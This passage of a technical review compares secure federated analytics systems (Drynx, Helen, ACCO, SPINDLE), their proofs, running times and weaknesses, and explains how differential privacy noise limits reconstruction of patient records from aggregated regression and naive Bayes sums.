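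No proof about the numbers alone can expose this, because a hospital that really had these patients would submit the same counts. Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh make the same point about a car that must report a speed between 0 and 200 km/h. Their system can reject 100,000 km/h, but a faulty car can still report a wrong speed within the range. Zheng and colleagues' guarantees likewise do not cover a party that deliberately chooses bad data.

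The hospitals therefore need evidence from outside the protocol. Commitments help because they fix what each hospital submitted. An inspector with legal access to C's patient files could recompute the counts and ask C to open its commitments. Even rare inspections may deter a hospital from lying.

### One actor posing as many parties

Record caps apply to each party separately, so a person who controls several parties can submit up to the cap for each. If someone registers 1,000 imaginary patients in the heart-rate test, each with a heart rate of 100 and a count of 1, every submission passes even the improved check, and the mean over all 9,922 patients rises from 70 to 73.

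This is called a Sybil attack. The usual defence is to control who may register. Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh suggest that the servers keep a list of registered clients' public keys, such as those of students enrolled at a university, and accept only submissions signed by those clients. They propose the list mainly to protect a client's privacy when an attacker supplies all the other submissions. Froelicher and colleagues also assume that participants in medical uses of Drynx are known and authorized, but leave how they are authorized to other systems.

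Three hospitals can easily check one another's identities. The risk is greater in a study that collects data from thousands of people's watches, because one person could register many devices. A hospital could also evade the cap without fake identities, by registering each of its clinics as a separate party. To prevent this, the parties could set one cap for each legal owner and divide it among that owner's clinics.

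## Complete systems and their measured costs

Drynx, Helen and ACCO each combine several of these tools into a working program, with published running times that date from 2019 to 2021. Since then, there appear to have been no new benchmarks of the three systems and no reports of hospitals or companies using one routinely.

### A regression query in Drynx

Suppose a researcher wants to predict the dose of a drug from the three hospitals' records. In the design by Froelicher and colleagues, the query goes through six steps:

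1. The querier broadcasts the query, unencrypted, through the computing nodes. It names the operation, the columns, the hospitals, any condition on the patients, and the allowed range of each submitted number.
2. Each hospital selects the matching patients and computes its sums. A hospital that finds the query too intrusive can use zeros instead.
3. The hospital encrypts every sum under the collective key and sends the ciphertexts to the computing nodes.
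4. The nodes form a tree. Each node adds up what it receives from the hospitals and from the nodes below it, then passes the result upwards, so the root ends up with the encrypted totals.
5. The nodes switch the totals to the querier's key, again using the tree.
6. The querier decrypts the totals and solves the system of equations for the weights.

The published list of sums for step 2 omits the squares of the features, which the equations need. With the squares included, a model with 20 features needs 252 numbers per hospital, as before.

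The tree saves time because nodes on the same level work in parallel. If each of six nodes has at most two directly below it, a message crosses two links to reach the root, whereas in a chain it could cross five.

Meanwhile, separate servers called verifying nodes check the work. Each verifying node uses the query to list the proofs it should receive. The hospitals send it signed range proofs, and the computing nodes send signed proofs of key switching. For the additions, the computing nodes send the ciphertexts they added and the result, so anyone can repeat the sum. The verifying node marks each proof as valid, invalid or missing and keeps a copy in its own database.

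At the end, one verifying node collects all the marks into a block. The others confirm that it recorded their marks correctly, sign the block and add it to a blockchain. Each block in a blockchain contains a hash of the previous one, so nobody can alter an old block unnoticed. An auditor who trusts enough of the verifying nodes needs to read only the new block, and reading it took 0.4 seconds in the tests. Other auditors can fetch and check the proofs themselves.

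The proofs of addition include the hospitals' ciphertexts, so keeping the databases for decades is risky. The blocks contain only the query and the marks, so the hospitals could keep the ledger and agree to delete the databases after an audit period.

### Who has to be honest

Froelicher and colleagues assume that queriers and hospitals may be malicious, and that at least one computing node follows the protocol. More than two thirds of the verifying nodes must be honest, so at least five out of seven.

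Checking in parallel makes the system fast, but the querier reads the result before the checks finish. If hospital B's range proof is invalid, the querier has to discard the model and repeat the query without B. The querier can then subtract the new totals from the old ones to learn what B submitted.

The delay also weakens the protection against dishonest computing nodes. In the published protocol, the root sends out half of the ciphertext, and the other nodes switch it without checking that it belongs to the total. A dishonest root could therefore substitute hospital A's ciphertext for the total (the misuse described in the section on encryption), and the proofs would expose this only afterwards.

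An honest node would have to repeat the additions to check the total first. For three hospitals with 252 sums each, the node would need only 48 kilobytes of signed ciphertexts.

### How many nodes check each proof

To save time, the verifying nodes check a random sample of the proofs. In the tests, each node had a 30% chance of checking each proof, such as the range proof for one number. Froelicher and colleagues say that each proof has a 98.5% chance of being checked by at least five of the seven nodes. This cannot be right, because on average only 2.1 nodes check each proof.

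The figure is wrong because the published calculation puts 91.8% into the formula for five nodes out of seven. That is the chance that at least one node checks a proof (1 − 0.7⁷). The formula should use 30%, the chance that a single node checks it. The correct values follow.

| Who checks a given proof | Probability |
|---|---|
| At least five of the seven nodes | 2.9% |
| At least one of the seven nodes | 91.8% |
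| At least one of five honest nodes | 83.2% |

If a hospital submits one number outside its range, there is therefore a 17% chance that no honest node notices at the time. With two such numbers, the chance falls to 3%. An auditor can still find the false proof later, because every verifying node stores all the proofs.

A fixed rota would work better than random checks. If three assigned nodes check each proof and at most two of the seven nodes are dishonest, at least one honest node checks every proof. Each node would then check 43% of the proofs instead of 30%.

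### Running times

Froelicher and colleagues simulated a network on 13 servers, with six computing nodes and seven verifying nodes. Every link had a bandwidth of 100 megabits per second and a delay of 20 milliseconds. Most tests had 60 parties.

With inputs of up to 2²⁰ (about a million), the querier received the result of every operation within 1.5 seconds. Verification took longer for operations that need more numbers. For a plain sum, verification added 0.6 seconds, bringing the total to 2 seconds.

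The best-known measurement is for logistic regression, which predicts the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. Twelve parties held 600,000 artificial records with 12 features. The querier received the model in less than 2 seconds, and the verifying nodes finished their checks in less than 22 seconds.

The text gives no separate time for linear regression, but the logistic test is a close guide. The usual cost function for logistic regression contains a logarithm and does not split into a fixed set of sums, so Drynx replaces the logarithm with a polynomial. If the polynomial is quadratic and *y* is 0 or 1, each party sends

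Σ(2*y* − 1)*x* and −Σ*xx*ᵀ

The first of these is the cross-product vector for outcomes recoded as −1 and 1, and the second is the negative of the Gram matrix. Linear regression on 12 features would need the same 104 distinct numbers. Minimising the quadratic cost gives the same weights, apart from a constant factor, as ridge regression on the recoded outcomes. On four medical datasets, this approximation classified between 70% and 78% of the test patients correctly. Two earlier methods for encrypted data were each tested on two of these datasets, and their accuracy ranged from 6 percentage points lower to 0.6 points higher.

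The number of records per party had little effect on the running time, because each party adds up its records before encrypting. The system takes longer if every patient is a separate party. Network delay matters more than network capacity. A hundredfold cut in capacity made a query only two to three times slower.

The times exclude producing and verifying the random noise that the nodes can add for privacy. This took another 11 seconds, but the nodes can do it in advance. The tests used the curve bn256, whose security margin has since shrunk, so a new deployment would need a larger and slower curve.

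### The size of the proofs

Sending the proofs takes up most of the verification time. When each party submits one number between 0 and 255, the range proofs are about 320 times as large as the encrypted answers. For ten parties, a table in the Drynx paper gives 1.28 kilobytes of answers, and the table's formula gives 0.41 megabytes of proofs. The table also lists 2.43 megabytes of proofs, which would make the ratio about 1,900, but that figure is close to what the formula gives for 60 parties.

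Each party sends a 5,856-byte proof to all seven verifying nodes. Pairing values from the first step of the proof account for almost four fifths of those bytes. The repaired proof from the section on range proofs leaves these values out.

For a regression with 20 features and sums of up to 2²⁰, the formula gives 25 megabytes of proofs per hospital, which take two seconds to send at 100 megabits per second. The repaired proofs would need less than 5 megabytes. The earlier example of a million records needs 41-bit sums, which would roughly double both proof sizes.

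### Prio on the same task

Froelicher and colleagues also ran the Prio prototype on a similar simulated network. The task was to find the lowest value held by any party, with values ranging from 0 to 999, so we can infer little about regression from the comparison. Each party submits a row of 1,000 numbers, which are zero at positions below its own minimum and non-zero from there on. The first non-zero position in the sum of these rows gives the overall minimum.

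Drynx was much faster than Prio when the parties used random numbers as the non-zero entries. This requires no range proofs, because any number is acceptable. When the parties used ones instead, they had to prove that every entry was 0 or 1, and Drynx took about as long as Prio.

That comparison favours Prio, because Drynx was also protecting against dishonest servers. Under Prio's assumption that all servers follow the protocol, one node is enough to verify each proof, and Drynx was then about twice as fast.

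Nobody has measured Prio and Drynx on the same regression. At the speed that Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh reported for 12 features, Prio would take about 7.6 minutes for 600,000 records, compared with 22 seconds for Drynx. Much of the difference arises because Prio verifies that each record's products are correct, while Drynx verifies only the ranges of 12 parties' sums.

### Helen: every party trusts only itself

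In Drynx, the querier sees the totals, and the hospitals must trust that at least one computing node is honest. Helen is for parties that accept neither condition. Zheng and colleagues designed it after talking to two large North American banks that wanted to detect money laundering together but would not rely on their competitors to behave well. They expected at most about ten organisations, each with up to millions of records and hundreds of features.

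Helen has no separate servers. The parties encrypt with Paillier, and each holds a share of the decryption key, so they can decrypt only together. At the end, they all learn the model but not the totals. This protection holds for an honest party even if all the others are malicious and work together.

Any party can stop the computation by refusing to continue. Dishonest parties may also receive the model and withhold it from the others. No protocol can rule this out when most participants may be malicious, but the victims would notice and could take legal action.

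Inverting a hidden matrix is slow. In the system by Hall and colleagues it took a day. Helen avoids it with the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM), in which each party inverts a matrix of its own, unencrypted. In every round, party *i* computes its own weights

*w*ᵢ = (*X*ᵢᵀ*X*ᵢ + ρ*I*)⁻¹ (*X*ᵢᵀ*y*ᵢ + ρ(*z* − *u*ᵢ))

Here *z* is the vector of shared weights, ρ is a public constant, and *u*ᵢ is a running total of the differences between the party's weights and the shared ones. For ordinary least squares, the new *z* is the average of *w*ᵢ + *u*ᵢ over all parties. Each party then adds *w*ᵢ − *z* to its *u*ᵢ.

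In an invented example with a single weight, hospital A has Σ*x*² = 4 and Σ*xy* = 8, so its own data give a weight of 2. Hospital B has Σ*x*² = 6 and Σ*xy* = 18, so its data give a weight of 3. The correct weight for the pooled data is (8 + 18)/(4 + 6) = 2.6. With ρ = 5 and all values starting at zero, the method proceeds as follows.

| Round | A's weight | B's weight | Shared weight |
|---|---|---|---|
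| 1 | 0.89 | 1.64 | 1.26 |
| 2 | 1.80 | 2.04 | 1.92 |
| 3 | 2.23 | 2.28 | 2.26 |
| 5 | 2.53 | 2.50 | 2.52 |
| 10 | 2.60 | 2.60 | 2.60 |

Zheng and colleagues always ran ten rounds, which they found was often enough for a reasonable error. The method also works for ridge regression and for the lasso, a variant that sets weak weights to exactly zero; only the formula for *z* changes.

### Proving that the data stay the same

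Every round uses the same inverted matrix and cross-product vector from each party. A dishonest party could try to change them partway through, or use a pair that no data could produce. Each party therefore encrypts both at the start, and the ciphertexts serve as commitments.

The party must also show that the two belong together. It could do this by committing to its whole table, but the proofs would then grow with the number of records. Helen uses the singular value decomposition instead, which writes any table *X* as a rotation *V*ᵀ, a stretch by factors σ₁, σ₂ and so on, and another rotation *U*. When the party computes *X*ᵀ*X*, the rotation *U* cancels. If Σ is the diagonal matrix of the stretch factors and Θ is the diagonal matrix with entries 1/(σ² + ρ), then

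*X*ᵀ*X* = *V*Σ²*V*ᵀ and (*X*ᵀ*X* + ρ*I*)⁻¹ = *V*Θ*V*ᵀ

The party encrypts *V*, Σ, Θ and a short vector *y*\*, which stands for its rotated target values. It then proves four statements about the hidden numbers:

- The inverted matrix equals *V*Θ*V*ᵀ.
- The cross-product vector equals *V*Σ*y*\*.
- *V*ᵀ*V* is the identity matrix, apart from rounding errors, so *V* really is a rotation.
- Each entry of Θ times the matching σ² + ρ is 1, apart from rounding errors.

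Since a square cannot be negative, these proofs rule out impossible Gram matrices like the one in the last section. But Helen does not cap the number of records, so a party can still invent any number of patients.

With 90 features, each party encrypts 16,560 numbers, or about 8.5 megabytes, regardless of how many records it has. By comparison, a table of 100,000 records with 90 features has 9 million entries.

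Proving a product of two 90-by-90 matrices entry by entry would take 729,000 multiplication proofs. Helen reduces this to 8,100. The verifier picks a random number, whose powers serve as weights for adding up the rows of the first factor and the rows of the claimed product. The party then proves only that the combined row of the first factor, multiplied by the second factor, equals the combined row of the product. A false product would almost certainly fail this test.

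During the rounds, each party multiplies the encrypted shared weights by its own matrix and proves that it used the matrix it committed to. Combining the results requires operations that Paillier does not support, such as the comparisons in the lasso and the removal of extra scaling factors. The parties therefore convert the ciphertexts into shares for SPDZ, a general protocol for secure computation that attaches authentication codes to every share so that the parties can detect tampering. Before decrypting the model, they check that nobody changed a number during the conversions.

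### What Helen's speed comparison measures

Zheng and colleagues ran Helen with four parties on 32-core cloud machines in Oregon and Northern Virginia. They compared it with a baseline that trains the model by gradient descent inside SPDZ.

| Dataset | Features | Records per party | Helen's speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas sensor readings | 16 | 1,000 | 21.5 times |
| Gas sensor readings | 16 | 1,000,000 | 20,689 times |
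| Release years of songs | 90 | 1,000 | 9.1 times |
| Release years of songs | 90 | 100,000 | 911 times |

In the last case, Helen took less than three hours, while the baseline would have taken an estimated three months. The predicted release years were off by 6.8 years on average, the same as with ordinary software on the pooled data.

The baseline is weak because it passes every record through the secure computation, so its time grows with the number of records. Most of its times for the main phase are extrapolated, because the programs were too large to compile. Since linear regression needs only the parties' sums, a fairer baseline would add these inside SPDZ and solve for the weights there, and its time would not grow with the number of records either. The largest overall speedup in the table is just over four orders of magnitude, although the figure in the abstract is up to five.

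The three hours are more informative than the speedups because they include the time needed to hide the totals from malicious parties. Most of this time is spent on computation. In a test with 50 features, the network accounted for about 2% of the time to prepare the data and 22% of the time to compute the model. The times exclude creating the shared Paillier key, which the parties need to do only once. The ciphertexts had 4,096 bits, which corresponds to a 2,048-bit *N*. Helen would be slower with the 3,072-bit *N* assumed in the earlier comparison of encryption schemes.

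### ACCO's honest majority

*ACCO* (Duan, Goyal and colleagues, 2021) describes a system for the same kind of task and reports a significant speedup over Helen. However, while both systems protect against malicious parties, ACCO does so only if more than half of all the parties are honest. With four parties, Helen tolerates three dishonest ones and ACCO only one. With three hospitals, any two that collude can defeat ACCO's protection, so it would not satisfy the banks that wanted to trust only themselves.

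In return, ACCO's security is information-theoretic, meaning that it does not depend on any mathematical problem being hard. Neither a quantum computer nor the weaknesses discovered in 2026 would affect the protocol itself. But such protocols assume private connections between the parties, and these are usually secured with ordinary internet encryption, which does depend on hard problems. An attacker who recorded all the traffic and later broke that encryption could combine the shares. The hospitals would therefore need post-quantum encryption on their connections.

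### What later systems leave out

Later systems each give up part of what Drynx and Helen try to provide. *Privacy-Preserving Federated Analytics using Multiparty Homomorphic Encryption* (Froelicher, 2021) describes SPINDLE, a successor to Drynx that uses lattice encryption and trains models by gradient descent. The model stays encrypted after training, and the parties use it together to make predictions. SPINDLE trained a logistic regression on 11,500 records with 90 features, divided among ten parties, in less than 54 seconds. The model's accuracy of 83.9% matched that of a model trained on the pooled data without encryption.

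SPINDLE protects a party's data even if all the other parties collude, but only if they follow the protocol. It assumes that everyone enters correct data and computes correctly, so it doesn't include the range proofs and proofs of computation that Drynx uses. SPINDLE's 54 seconds are therefore not comparable with Helen's three hours, even though both tests used 90 features.

Lesaignoux and colleagues made the opposite choice in 2026. In their system for federated learning, a server excludes model updates that point in an unusual direction and proves that it applied the rule correctly. Producing and checking the proofs takes minutes. The public learns nothing about individual updates, not even how many were rejected, but the server sees every update unencrypted. They deliberately did not hide the updates from the server, because rules for excluding outliers rely on comparisons and sorting,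 which take a lot of computation on hidden numbers.

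## What the totals and the model still reveal

Encryption protects the hospitals' sums only until decryption. Someone then reads the totals, or at least the model, and either can reveal facts about one hospital or one patient.

### Subtracting what is already known

If *N* − 1 of the *N* parties pool their sums, they can subtract them from the totals and get the last party's sums exactly, as in the example of the hospitals' ages. Longer keys and more computing nodes do not prevent this, because the subtraction needs only the decrypted result.

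Two runs can reveal as much as a coalition. Suppose hospital B adds one patient between two regressions, and the querier subtracts the old Gram matrix from the new one. The difference is *xx*ᵀ, where *x* holds the new patient's features. Since the first feature is always 1, the first row of this matrix lists those features. Subtracting the old cross-product vector from the new one likewise gives a vector whose first entry is the patient's target value.

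Publishing only the weights does not always prevent this. Take the five patients in the dosing example, and suppose an attacker knows the sums *A*₀ and *b*₀ for everyone except the 100 kg patient. The published weights θ = (0.6, 1.8) solve (*A*₀ + *xx*ᵀ)θ = *b*₀ + *xy*, so

*A*₀θ − *b*₀ = (*y* − θᵀ*x*) *x*

The left side is (−0.6, −3). The first entry of *x* is 1, so dividing by −0.6 gives *x* = (1, 5). This means the patient weighs 100 kg. The model predicts 9.6 mg for this patient, and adding −0.6 gives the true dose of 9 mg. The attack fails if the patient's data point lies exactly on the fitted line, and rounding the weights makes it less precise.

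In Drynx the querier also chooses which patients to include, and can send two queries whose conditions differ by a single person. Froelicher and colleagues say that encryption hides a hospital's refusal to answer, but the querier always receives the total number of records. If that total drops from 750 to 250 and the querier knows that hospital B has 500 patients, the querier can tell that B refused.

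Small counts can identify people without any subtraction. If the hospitals have only one patient with a certain rare diagnosis, the naive Bayes counts for that diagnosis reveal that patient's twelve test results. Statistical agencies often suppress small counts before publication, but the computing nodes cannot determine which encrypted totals are small.

### Recovering patients from a Gram matrix

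Hanada, Shimokawa and Maruo (2026), in *Differentially Private One-Shot Federated Inference for Linear Mixed Models*, recovered three patients' records from real COVID-19 testing data. A cardiology site had three patients and three yes/no features: a positive test, male sex and drive-through testing. Its Gram matrix was

| | Positive | Male | Drive-through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 1 | 0 | 0 |
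| Male | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Drive-through | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The diagonal shows one positive test, one man and no drive-through tests. The zero for "positive and male" means the man tested negative, so the three patients must be a woman who tested positive, a man who tested negative and a woman who tested negative. For larger tables, a solver lists every possible pattern of answers and searches for an assignment of patients to patterns that produces the matrix.

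With three yes/no features there are eight patterns, and the matrix and the number of patients give seven sums. The only way to change the table without changing any of these sums is to add the same number of patients to each of four patterns and remove that number from each of the other four. This requires at least four patients, so the table for three or fewer can always be recovered. For example, four patients with the patterns 000, 110, 101 and 011 have the same sums as four with 100, 010, 001 and 111. With ten features there are 1,024 patterns and only 56 sums, so the sums for a large group usually fit many different tables. However, a quarter of the 70 sites in the testing data had at most four patients.

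Even with numeric features, the totals can reveal individual records when a group is small. In the dosing example, hospital A can subtract its own sums from the totals and find that B has two patients with Σ*x* = 8, Σ*x*² = 34, Σ*y* = 14, Σ*y*² = 106 and Σ*xy* = 60. The first two sums are only possible if the *x* values are 3 and 5, so the patients weigh 80 and 100 kg. Their doses must be 5 and 9 mg, and A can tell from Σ*xy* that the heavier patient takes 9 mg.

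Because real measurements are rounded, B can sometimes work out A's table from the sums. If B knows that A records doses in whole milligrams and weights in steps of 10 kg, only one table fits A's three patients. If the values could be arbitrary decimals, infinitely many tables would give the same sums for three or more patients.

Even when nobody can reconstruct the records, an attacker who already has someone's data may be able to test whether that person took part. *FPLIER* (2026) describes such a test for gene measurements when the server sees only the summed matrix. The server finds the matrix's main directions of variation, projects the candidate's measurements onto them and checks how much is left over. A small remainder suggests that the person was in the data. The test is most informative when there are more features than people, because the participants' records then cover only some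 of the possible directions. It would be much less informative for a total over thousands of patients with 20 features.

### Noise with a guarantee

Differential privacy limits all these attacks by adding random noise to the result. A procedure *M* is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two tables *D* and *D*′ that differ in one record and any set *S* of possible outputs,

P(*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*) ≤ *e*^ε × P(*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*) + δ

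With ε = 0.1, including a patient's record can raise the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most 1.1, apart from the added term δ. With ε = 1 the factor is 2.7, and with ε = 10 it is 22,000. To be useful, δ should be far below one divided by the number of records, because a procedure that published one randomly chosen record in full would satisfy the definition with δ equal to that fraction.

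The amount of noise depends on the sensitivity Δ, the most that one record can change the released numbers. Laplace noise with scale *s* has a density proportional to *e*^(−|*z*|/*s*), so a shift of Δ changes the density by a factor of at most *e*^(Δ/*s*). Setting *s* = Δ/ε gives the guarantee with δ = 0. When several numbers are released, Δ is the largest possible sum of their absolute changes. For Gaussian noise, the sensitivity is instead the largest possible Euclidean length of the change, Δ₂, and the standard deviation is Δ₂√(2 ln(1.25/δ))/ε. The usual proof of this formula covers only ε below 1.

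In naive Bayes with twelve tests, adding a patient raises thirteen counts by 1 (one class count and twelve feature counts), so Δ = 13 and Δ₂ = √13. In regression, one patient contributes *xx*ᵀ to the Gram matrix. The length of this contribution, taken over all its entries, is the squared length of *x*. If every record has length at most 1, the sensitivity is 1. If each of the *d* features lies between −1 and 1, the sensitivity is at most *d*.

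The table gives the standard deviation of the noise on each number for ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, with all features and targets between −1 and 1. It counts each entry of the symmetric Gram matrix once.

| Released numbers | Δ | Δ₂ | Laplace noise | Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One patient count | 1 | 1 | 1.4 | 4.8 |
| 1,220 naive Bayes counts | 13 | 3.6 | 18 | 17 |
| 252 regression sums | 252 | 15.9 | 356 | 77 |

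These figures are for adding or removing one patient. Hanada and colleagues instead consider replacing one patient with another, which at most doubles the sensitivity. The noise does not depend on the number of records, so an error of 77 is serious in a sum over 750 patients but negligible in a sum over a million.

Each further release uses more of the privacy budget, and two releases with ε = 1 together guarantee only ε = 2. But the querier can do any calculation with numbers that are already noisy without using more of the budget, so a single noisy Gram matrix is enough to compare many penalties and choices of features.

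### Protecting a patient or a hospital

The guarantee above hides one record. For two tables that differ in *k* records, it weakens from ε to *k*ε, so it does not hide what kind of patients a hospital has. *Fed-BRDECS* (2026) makes this objection to sharing noisy cluster counts, from which a server can estimate the make-up of each participant's data. In the flu example, half of hospital C's 100 patients have flu, compared with a fifth of B's. If each hospital published its own counts, noise of a few patients would not conceal that difference.

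To hide a whole hospital, the noise must cover the largest change one hospital can make to the totals. Range proofs and record caps limit that change. If hospital B may contribute at most 500 patients aged 0 to 120, adding or removing B changes the sum of ages by at most 60,000. For naive Bayes, range proofs alone would let B change 1,220 counts by up to 500 each, or 610,000 in total. Checking that the counts agree with each other and with the record cap reduces this to 500 × 13 = 6,500.

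Laplace noise with a scale of 6,500 would still overwhelm the data from three hospitals with 750 patients. Hiding a whole party is realistic only when there are many parties with little data each. If 10,000 people each contribute one record from their own watch, hiding a party is the same as hiding a record.

Limiting a party's sums does not ensure that each of its records is within range. Suppose a clerk at B enters an age of 430. B's total remains far below 60,000, so the range proof succeeds. But removing that patient changes the total by 430, while the noise that protects individual patients is scaled for a change of at most 120. The guarantee for this patient weakens from ε to about 3.6ε. An honest hospital can avoid this by clipping, or replacing any value outside the agreed range with the nearest limit before adding. The other hospitals need proofs about individual records to verify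 that it did so.

### Who adds the noise

The simplest option is for the querier to decrypt the totals and add noise before publishing anything. This needs the least noise, but the querier sees the exact totals.

Alternatively, each party can add noise before encrypting. In the baseline method of *Efficient and Accurate Range Counting on Privacy-preserving Spatial Data Federation* (2023), each data owner adds enough Laplace noise to protect its own count, and a server adds up the noisy counts. With *N* parties, the total has √*N* times as much noise as necessary. In *Locally Differentially Private Naive Bayes Classification* (2019), each person randomizes their own record instead, so the noise grows with the square root of the number of people.

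If only the total will be decrypted, each party can add less noise. *Private Federated Statistics in an Interactive Setting* (2022) derives a stronger privacy guarantee for the sum than for any single report, and the improvement depends on how many people take part. With Gaussian noise, each of *N* parties can add 1/*N* of the required variance. But colluding parties can subtract their own noise, so if *t* of them might collude, each party must add 1/(*N* − *t*) of the variance. If any two of three hospitals might collude, each hospital must add the full variance.

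Noise also interferes with the proofs. A true count of 0 may become −5 and fail its range proof, and noisy feature counts no longer add up to the class count. The hospitals can encrypt the noise separately and prove their statements about the exact counts, but a dishonest hospital might then submit zero as its noise.

In Drynx, the computing nodes jointly add the noise, using a protocol from UnLynx. The nodes first agree on a public list of values that follow a Laplace distribution. Each node in turn shuffles the list, re-encrypts it and proves that it changed none of the values. The nodes then add the first values on the final list to the encrypted totals. If at least one node keeps its shuffle secret, nobody knows which values the nodes added.

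Because the list is finite, δ cannot be zero. Suppose the largest value on the list is 5 and the querier reads a noisy count of 85. A true count of 79 would need noise of 6, so the querier can rule it out. Froelicher and colleagues give δ as one divided by the length of the list, which is 0.01 for the 100 values in their timing test. That is too large for hundreds of patients. Reducing δ to one in a million requires a list of a million values. If the work grows in proportion, shuffling and checking would take about 30 hours instead of 11 seconds.

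A regression with 252 sums also needs 252 noise values, more than that list contains. Even a list of exactly 252 values would be unsafe, because the querier could subtract the list's public total from the total of the noisy sums and learn the exact total of the true sums. The nodes could avoid this by shuffling a separate list for each sum.

### Naive Bayes with noisy counts

Noise has little effect on large counts. In the fever example, the totals were 80 feverish patients with flu and 30 without. If noise changed these to 83 and 27, the probability of flu given fever would rise from 0.727 to 0.755. But if a test result occurred in only 2 of 1,000 patients with some diagnosis, noise with a standard deviation of 18 would hide that count. The querier can set negative counts to zero and apply additive smoothing without weakening the privacy guarantee.

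*Fuzzi* (2019) tested such a classifier on Spambase, a public collection of about 4,600 emails, after reducing word frequencies and similar features to yes/no values. With ε = 7.7, the classifier labelled 69% of the test emails correctly, compared with 72% without noise. The emails were all in one table, but a classifier built from the hospitals' totals would lose the same accuracy if noise were added only once. An ε of 7.7 is a weak guarantee, since it lets one record change the probability of a result by a factor of up to about 2,200. The querier may get better accuracy by dividing the privacy budget unevenly among the features, which made a difference in the tests in *Differentially Private Naive Bayes Classifier using Smooth Sensitivity* (2020).

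If each party adds its own noise, as in the experiments by Torrijos and colleagues, the noise in the total grows with the number of parties. Summing the counts under encryption and adding noise only to the total would avoid this.

### Why nearly collinear features suffer most

Regression is more sensitive to noise than naive Bayes because the querier has to solve a system of equations. In the two-feature example from the section on dishonest parties, *A* = [[100, 90], [90, 100]], *b* = (190, 190) and both weights are 1. The eigenvalues of *A* are 190 for the direction (1, 1) and 10 for the direction (1, −1). Solving the system divides the noise in each direction by that direction's eigenvalue. Noise of (5, 5) in *b* changes both weights to 1.03, but noise of (5, −5) changes them to 1.5 and 0.5.

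Noise in the Gram matrix can be worse, because it changes the eigenvalues. If it raises the off-diagonal entries from 90 to 102, the smaller eigenvalue becomes −2. With noise of (5, −5) in *b* as well, the weights become −1.56 and 3.44. Noise of 12 is not unusual here, since ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵ require a standard deviation of 9.7 for this matrix.

Predictions are less distorted than the weights for patients who resemble those in the data. The model predicts 1.88 instead of 2 for a patient whose features are both 1. It predicts −5 instead of 0 for a patient with the features 1 and −1, but the data included only five patients whose two features differed.

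A ridge penalty makes the solution more stable. With λ = 20, the same noise gives weights of 1.13 and 0.58. AdaSSP, from *Revisiting differentially private linear regression* (2018), sets this penalty automatically. It uses a third of the privacy budget to make a noisy estimate of the smallest eigenvalue of the Gram matrix, from which it chooses a penalty that is large only when the eigenvalue is small. It uses the other two thirds to add noise to the Gram matrix and the cross-product vector. The smallest eigenvalue is not a sum over the hospitals, so the computing nodes cannot find it by adding ciphertexts. The hospitals could instead fix the penalty in advance or let the querier choose it from the noisy matrix.

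The method needs enough data to outweigh the penalty, which can reach about 240 for 21 features, records of length at most 1, ε = 1, δ = 10⁻⁶ and a 5% chance of failure. With 750 patients, the eigenvalues sum to at most 750 and average at most 36, so the penalty would suppress most of the model. With a million patients, the average can reach 47,600, and the penalty matters only in directions where the data vary very little.

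### A better method than noisy sums

AdaSSP was the leading method for data with known bounds until January 2026, when *Near-Optimal Private Linear Regression via Iterative Hessian Mixing* (Lev, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2026) introduced a more accurate one. The new method starts with all weights at zero and usually takes three steps. In each step it multiplies the table by a fresh random matrix, which turns the records into random mixtures, adds noise if needed, and computes an approximate Gram matrix from the mixtures. It also computes how far the current weights' predictions miss the targets, clips these errors, multiplies them by the features and adds noise. Solving the linear system formed by the approximate matrix and this noisy product gives the correction to the weights.

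The mixtures already hide individual records to some extent, so they need less added noise when the data vary enough in every direction. The proven bound on the extra squared error is smaller than AdaSSP's by a factor of up to √*d* for *d* features, or about 4.6 for 21 features, if the largest and smallest eigenvalues are not too far apart.

Lev and colleagues compared the methods on 33 public datasets with 90 to about 525,000 training records and 3 to 385 features, for ε between 0.1 and 10. The new method matched or beat AdaSSP throughout. In 19 of the 33 datasets, the features were nearly collinear, with a smallest eigenvalue below 0.001 after scaling every record to length at most 1.

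The hospitals could run this method on encrypted sums, because each can mix its own records and the sum of their mixtures is a mixture of the whole table. But for 21 features and a million records, the published settings require each hospital to encrypt about 4,100 numbers in each of three rounds, instead of encrypting 252 numbers once.

### Noise in one-shot federated regression

Alsulaimawi also tested noisy sums, using 100 features and 20 parties with 500 records each, as in the test without noise. The table compares the resulting mean squared error with that of 100 rounds of federated averaging under the same stated privacy budget, with δ = 10⁻⁵.

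| ε | Noisy sums | Noisy federated averaging |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.070 | 0.031 |
| 0.5 | 0.015 | 0.012 |
| 1 | 0.012 | 0.011 |
| 2 | 0.0102 | 0.0105 |
| 10 | 0.0100 | 0.0103 |
| No noise | 0.0100 | 0.0103 |

At small ε, solving the equations amplifies the noise in the Gram matrix, whereas the noise in federated averaging partly cancels over the rounds. At larger ε, the single release is better because it does not divide its privacy budget among 100 rounds.

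Every party in this test added the full noise because the server had access to each matrix separately. Alsulaimawi suggests adding noise only to a securely computed total, which would reduce the noise by a factor of √20, or about 4.5. The error at ε = 0.1 would then be close to the 0.015 in the table for ε = 0.5.

The stated values of ε are too low, however. The noise is scaled for records of length at most 1, but the paper does not describe clipping the test data to that length. If the 100 features each have a variance near 1, as the reported errors suggest, a typical record has a squared length of about 100. The noise in the Gram matrix is then about 100 times too small for the stated guarantee, and the row for ε = 0.1 shows roughly the accuracy lost at ε = 10.

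Hanada and colleagues' results need a similar correction. They report a baseline ε₀, but the actual ε is 2*p* times as large for *p* features, so ε₀ = 8 in their six-feature simulations means ε = 96. They also claim in the abstract to protect the privacy of whole sites, although the definition in the paper protects one record. Even at ε = 96, the estimated standard errors for one weight were about 1,200 times too large with 20 sites and 33 times too large with 100, and became accurate only with 200.

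At ε₀ = 8, the noise made it much harder for the solver to recover whole tables. But with three yes/no features and δ = 0.01, the noise has a standard deviation of only 0.39, so rounding to the nearest whole number still recovers a given count about four times out of five.
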